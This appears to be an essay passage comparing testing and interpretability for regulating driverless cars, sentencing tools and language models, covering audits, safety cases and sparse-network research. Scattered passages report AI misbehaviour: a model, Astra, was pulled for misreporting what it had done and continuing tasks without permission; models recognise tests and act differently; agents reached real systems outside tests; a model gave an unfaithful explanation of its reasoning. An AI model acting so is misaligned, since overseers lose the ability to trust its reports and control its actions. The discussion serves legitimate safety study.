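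These results cover only Waymo and the places where it drives. Analysts consider it a limitation that the cars use only city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested another driving system, the open-source Autoware.Universe, in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 1,000 times as often per mile as an average human driver. The tests also revealed previously unknown dangerous situations. A regulator who required such tests could have kept this system off public roads without inspecting its code.

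### A failure that the tests missed

In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, Waymo's main competitor at the time. The taxi braked but hit her as well. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise described the error in a recall notice to federal regulators and changed the software in all 950 of its cars.

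Pulling over after a minor collision is usually sensible, and a test that ended at impact would have missed the danger. More test miles might not have revealed it soon either, because the situation was unusual. Someone reviewing the plain rule "after a side impact, pull over" might have asked what would happen if a person was under the car. But the rule could have looked reasonable, and the reviewer would also have had to guess that the software might misjudge where the impact was. A simple monitor that kept the car still after any collision with a person would have been safer, if the car could detect that it had hit someone.

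A serious crash doesn't always show that a test missed something. In *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem*, Hawkins (2026) reports that a Waymo car struck a child outside a school in Santa Monica, which led to a federal inquiry. A careful human driver might have hit the child too, and harder. Investigators can examine that possibility because the car records what its sensors detect and how it moves. They can also replay the same seconds with different software. Parole decisions can't be checked this way, because nobody can observe what a prisoner would have done if the decision had been different.

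### What would carry over to courts and hospitals

Driving suits a testing regime partly because people can recognise most failures, such as crashes, without relying on the company's opinion of its software. In sentencing, people dispute even how to measure failure, because arrest records are an imperfect record of crime. Medicine is in between, because deaths are easy to identify but researchers can't always tell whether an early cancer would have done harm or whether a patient had sepsis.

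Feedback is also much faster on the road than in medicine or the courts. A car's mistake usually shows within seconds, and the developer can change the software that week. Researchers in the Swedish screening trial had to wait at least two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. Courts wait about as long to see whether people they release offend again, and they can't learn whether the people they keep in prison would have done so. The developer of a driverless car, by contrast, sees what happens on every trip.

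A large number of trials matters most when failures are rare. Waymo needed tens of millions of miles of driving to learn about serious injuries. The three-rule recidivism model, by contrast, makes a wrong prediction for one person in three, so a test on 1,000 people can measure its error rate to within three percentage points. Courts therefore have plenty of cases for testing a score, but their records of outcomes are unreliable.

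A person injured by a driverless car can usually prove the injury and claim compensation without knowing how the network chose its path. A prisoner denied parole because of a wrong score has no comparable proof, since serving the rest of his sentence looks the same whether the score was right or wrong. To show that there was a mistake, he has to find it in his file or in the calculation.

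## General-purpose language models

Large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks with billions of weights. Developers train them to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, then to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. The same model may draft a letter and summarise a patient's file, and its wrong answers can look just like its right ones. A driverless car, by contrast, does one task, and its failures usually leave visible damage.

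Nobody knows how to build an interpretable model that does all this equally well, and Rudin accepts that complicated networks dominate language tasks. Her conditional mandate therefore wouldn't keep these models off the market, though it could restrict particular uses. It would forbid a court from asking a chatbot how likely a defendant was to reoffend, unless the chatbot predicted better than a readable model, such as a short list of rules. But if a clerk asks the same chatbot to summarise the defendant's file, there is no readable summariser to compare it with. A regulator then has to choose between prohibiting that use and requiring more rigorous testing.

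Rudin's later default in favour of interpretable models doesn't settle the question for general-purpose language models, because it makes an exception where building an interpretable model is impractical. London's regime starts by specifying the decision a model is for, but a general-purpose model isn't made for a particular decision. A hospital could trial a language model for summarising discharge letters, but a good result wouldn't justify letting doctors ask it about drug doses.

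### The objection that tests need a causal theory

Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that more rigorous testing won't work either. In their view, regulators can learn from a test only if a causal theory links its result to untested cases. For crash tests, the theory is that force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 50 km/h should also withstand one at any lower speed. Drug trials similarly rely on biology. If the right dose depends on body weight, doctors can use a trial on patients of a certain weight to predict how other patients of that weight will respond.

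Training lets a neural network use any pattern that helps, so a model can pass a safety test by relying on the wrong one. Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three of them dangerous. The toy refuses the dangerous requests and answers the rest, but all the dangerous requests contain the word "help" and none of the safe ones do. A toy that refused any request containing "help" would pass this test, but would still explain how to build a bomb to a child who asked without using that word.

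Their conclusion that nobody can know whether a test predicts future behaviour, however large the test is, goes too far. Suppose testers draw 30,000 requests at random from those that children really make, and the toy gives no dangerous answers. By the formula used for driverless cars, the testers can be 95% confident that the toy fails on fewer than one such request in 10,000, whatever pattern it uses. That may not be good enough. If children make a million requests a day, the toy could still give up to 100 dangerous answers daily, and the test doesn't cover people who deliberately search for wording that gets past the safeguards.

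Stanovsky and colleagues also warn that developers may keep changing a model until it passes. Suppose a model fails on 5% of requests in general, and to pass a test it must handle all 100 requests correctly. It has only a 0.6% chance of passing. But if the developer tries 200 equally bad versions with independent results, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will pass. A regulator can guard against this by using new, secret test cases each time and limiting the number of attempts.

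London's example of aspirin is a problem for Stanovsky and colleagues' argument, since doctors had good evidence that the drug relieved pain long before they knew how. In reply to a similar objection, Stanovsky and colleagues argue that regulators of drugs and cars use the best theory available and revise it when something goes wrong, whereas deep learning has no theory to revise. But their own example of thalidomide supports the case for testing. Companies sold the drug for morning sickness, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of infants. The American regulator responded by demanding stricter trials, but didn't require manufacturers to explain how their drugs worked.

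Doctors prescribing aspirin have good reason to expect new cases to resemble old ones, because every tablet contains the same substance, people's bodies respond to it in broadly similar ways, and nobody taking it is trying to make it fail. A chatbot's users can type anything, and its developer may replace the model next month. These differences are a strong objection to a claim that a chatbot is safe in general, but a much weaker one to a claim about one narrow task with a steady supply of similar cases.

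Evidence from deployed systems also counts against the strongest version of the objection. Engineers have no causal theory of the networks in Waymo's taxis, but the taxis have injury crashes far less often than human drivers do.

Testing has a more mixed record with language models. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that, during limited use by the company's staff, failed in ways existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests. Two months later, internal tests led it to cancel the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and would continue tasks without asking permission. Testing caught serious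 faults in Astra, but the earlier case shows that a model can pass its tests and still have other faults.

Stanovsky and colleagues propose dividing uses into two groups. Where a failure would be too serious, as with medical devices or border control, a person would have to oversee and answer for every decision, however well the model scored. For less serious uses, such as games or spam filters, the model would carry a warning label like those on cigarettes.

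The first rule would allow the Swedish breast-screening system, in which a radiologist read every mammogram. It would also put a person back in charge of driverless taxis, despite their crash record. The rule relies on people catching the model's mistakes, which they often failed to do in the experiments on apartment prices and biased diagnoses. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise that an overseer may become a "rubber stamp" and call for research on how to prevent this. But their proposal still depends on the kind of evidence they distrust, because a regulator would have to test the person and the model together to find out whether the overseer helps.

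### What audits and evaluations measure

Illinois has passed the first American law requiring independent audits of the companies building the most advanced models. Its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), and the law takes effect in 2027.

The annual audits begin in January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, if that is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws without the audit requirement.

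A large developer must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. As DLA Piper (2026) explains, the auditor reports on whether the developer complies with the law's section on these frameworks, assesses its internal controls and recommends improvements. The audit therefore measures whether a company does what it has promised, not how often its model gives dangerous answers, so a company that promised little could do well in it. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, according to Wilson Sonsini, so a person harmed by a model can't sue under it.

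Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. It may use this power to check whether the developer is obeying the Act when documents are not enough to determine this, or to investigate large-scale risks from the most capable models. Such an evaluation could produce direct evidence about a model's behaviour, which the Illinois audit is not required to do. But the Act sets no maximum failure rate, so the Commission would have to decide what to measure and how much risk to accept.

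Outside evaluators mostly test what a model can do, such as breaking into a computer system or helping someone make a weapon, and how easily people can get round its safeguards. A model that fails a dangerous task might have completed it with better instructions or more time. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run such tests for three years. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress has outpaced several of the practices used to oversee advanced models, and that some risks now arise during development. The institute wants to help develop technical standards but isn't seeking to make any compulsory.

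Evaluators who can only send questions to a finished model can't examine how the company trains it. According to a summary of a September 2026 paper, which appears alongside GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, embedded assessments allow deeper examination of risks that depend on a company's internal systems and practices.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for developers to write structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says these documents should ideally be safety cases, but calls that an "aspirational north star". It says the arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new complexity emerges as models become more capable.

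The proposed evidence is mainly about the company's controls. The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists checks on training data, secure test environments, tamper-proof records of what models did, and live monitoring that can pause a run. These guidelines don't cover how people use a model after training. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties safety cases to deployment in a given context. A good case that a model was trained securely wouldn't show that a hospital could safely use it to summarise patients' files. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage.

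InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders went further in December, calling for companies to prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit on ability. They would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that gave every correct next word a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a lower figure is better. A regulator could use perplexity to decide when to demand evidence of safety, but not as that evidence, because it measures ability. OpenAI's published figures come from internal code that outsiders can't check, and the proposal doesn't say who would enforce the limits.

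All these regimes share two practical problems. Models can recognise some tests, and Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* reports a warning from the International AI Safety Report 2026 that they may behave differently in use. Tests can also cause harm. In 2026, some AI agents (models that act through software tools) reached real systems outside the test, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes one case.

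### Reading a network after training

Some researchers examine a language model's internal numbers to try to work out what it computes. One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites those numbers as a longer list in which nearly all the entries are zero. Suppose one entry rises above zero whenever the text concerns contract law. Researchers can raise that entry artificially and see whether the model starts writing about contracts. If it does, they have some evidence of the entry's effect that they couldn't get just by observing it.

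The results don't always carry over to new text. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that found an entry linked to refusing harmful requests when the model read chat conversations, but the same interpretation failed on ordinary web pages. The paper also cites researchers who used such entries to improve a model's work on programming tasks that involve searching for patterns in text.

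Simpler methods often work as well as interpretability methods, or better. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) cite a comparison in which rewording a model's instructions or giving it a little extra training often controlled its behaviour better than adjusting its internal numbers. They want researchers to make such comparisons routinely and to judge interpretability by the decisions it improves. Developers have begun to use interpretability for some decisions. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined a model's internal activity during a safety audit.

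*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. Asked how it had reached the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The answer was right, but this post-hoc explanation was unfaithful to the actual computation. A judge who asked a chatbot to explain its advice could also get an unfaithful explanation and have no simple way to notice.

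This kind of tracing is slow. The researchers said they needed a few hours to understand the calculation behind a prompt of only tens of words, and that they got satisfying results for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they captured only part of what the model was doing. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take one person well over a year of full-time work.

### Networks trained to be easier to read

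Another approach is to make the network simpler during training. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. For each of several simple tasks, such as closing a quotation in computer code with the right kind of mark, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task. These parts, called circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. When the researchers disabled only a circuit, performance on its task fell sharply, which showed that the network relied on that circuit for the task.

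*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can give a meaning to a substantial share of the nonzero weights in sparse networks, far more than in ordinary networks. It also counts the zero weights as interpretable, which is fair in a sense, because they do nothing. But a person who spent ten seconds on each of a million nonzero weights would need about 2,800 hours, and would still have to work out how the weights act together.

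Sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary networks of equal ability, according to the 2025 paper. The 2025 models are tiny by current standards, so they don't qualify as an equally capable alternative that the conditional mandate could require. A company might instead use a sparse network to study an ordinary one. The paper describes "bridges" that translate between the internal numbers of the two, so that researchers can run some layers from one and some from the other. This would produce another post-hoc explanation, but researchers could test its faithfulness by swapping layers.

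### How much assurance reading can give

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people need to understand these models before they become much more powerful, which he thought might happen by 2026 or 2027. He wanted something like a brain scan that could reveal whether a model was inclined to deceive people or seek power, and he set a goal for Anthropic to reliably detect most problems this way by 2027. He drew hope from an exercise in which one team deliberately gave a model a fault and several others found it, some of them with interpretability tools.

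Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability tools can provide assurance by themselves. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he argues that current methods make too many errors and miss too much for a failure to find deception to count as proof that there is none. He doesn't expect testing models from the outside to be highly reliable either, and recommends using both as separate layers of protection. Orgad and colleagues report that Nanda and others have since favoured working on specific practical problems over trying to reverse-engineer whole models.

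Nanda's doubts are compatible with much of Amodei's case, because finding a fault is easier than showing that there are none. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of containing a fault, and a method finds 90% of planted faults and never raises a false alarm. If the method is as good at finding real faults and it finds nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. If real faults are harder to find and the method catches only half of them, the chance falls only to about 5%. Developers have to guess the detection rate for real faults, because they can measure it only for planted ones. Orgad and colleagues say that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms is still "largely unsolved", even for models whose weights anyone can inspect.

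### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

Lee and colleagues argue that interpreting a model should count as a way of evaluating it, because two models with the same test scores may reach their answers by very different means. They set three standards for any claim about how a model works:

- *Falsifiable*: an experiment on the model could prove the claim wrong.
- *Reproducible*: researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the work or use different text.
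- *Predictive*: the claim tells people how the model will behave in cases they haven't yet tried.

A model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish illustrates the problem, because it has to choose a masculine or feminine form. Suppose that in its training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. Researchers find a unit in the network that becomes active before the masculine form. The unit might respond to the profession, which would suggest bias, or to evidence that the person is male, which wouldn't. More text of the same kind can't show which, so the researchers need sentences about women who are doctors and men who aren't.

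Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against their standards. These include concept bottlenecks, which make a network reason through ideas that experts have named; attention maps, which show which words a model gave weight to; and probes, which are small programs meant to read a particular fact from a network's internal numbers.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
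| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention maps | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

None meets all three, though these judgements come from one team's position paper. Concept bottlenecks come closest to what Rudin wants. In one study of knee x-rays, predictions improved considerably when experts corrected the concepts the model had identified, much as Caruana's doctors could correct the asthma term. But experts have to choose the concepts for each task, which would be a huge job for a general-purpose model.

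An interpretation that met the standards would answer part of Stanovsky and colleagues' objection. If a researcher found that the toy's refusals depended on the word "help", she could predict that it would answer a dangerous request without that word, and a tester could check this in seconds. Her finding would give the tester a reason to choose that case from all the possible ones, as the asthma rule did for the pneumonia team, and the result would show whether she had understood the toy correctly.

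Few people outside the companies that build the most capable models can examine their inner workings, because most methods require the network's weights, which the companies keep secret. The European Commission could demand access to the weights, and embedded assessors might negotiate it. An Illinois auditor could complete the required report without anyone having looked inside the model.
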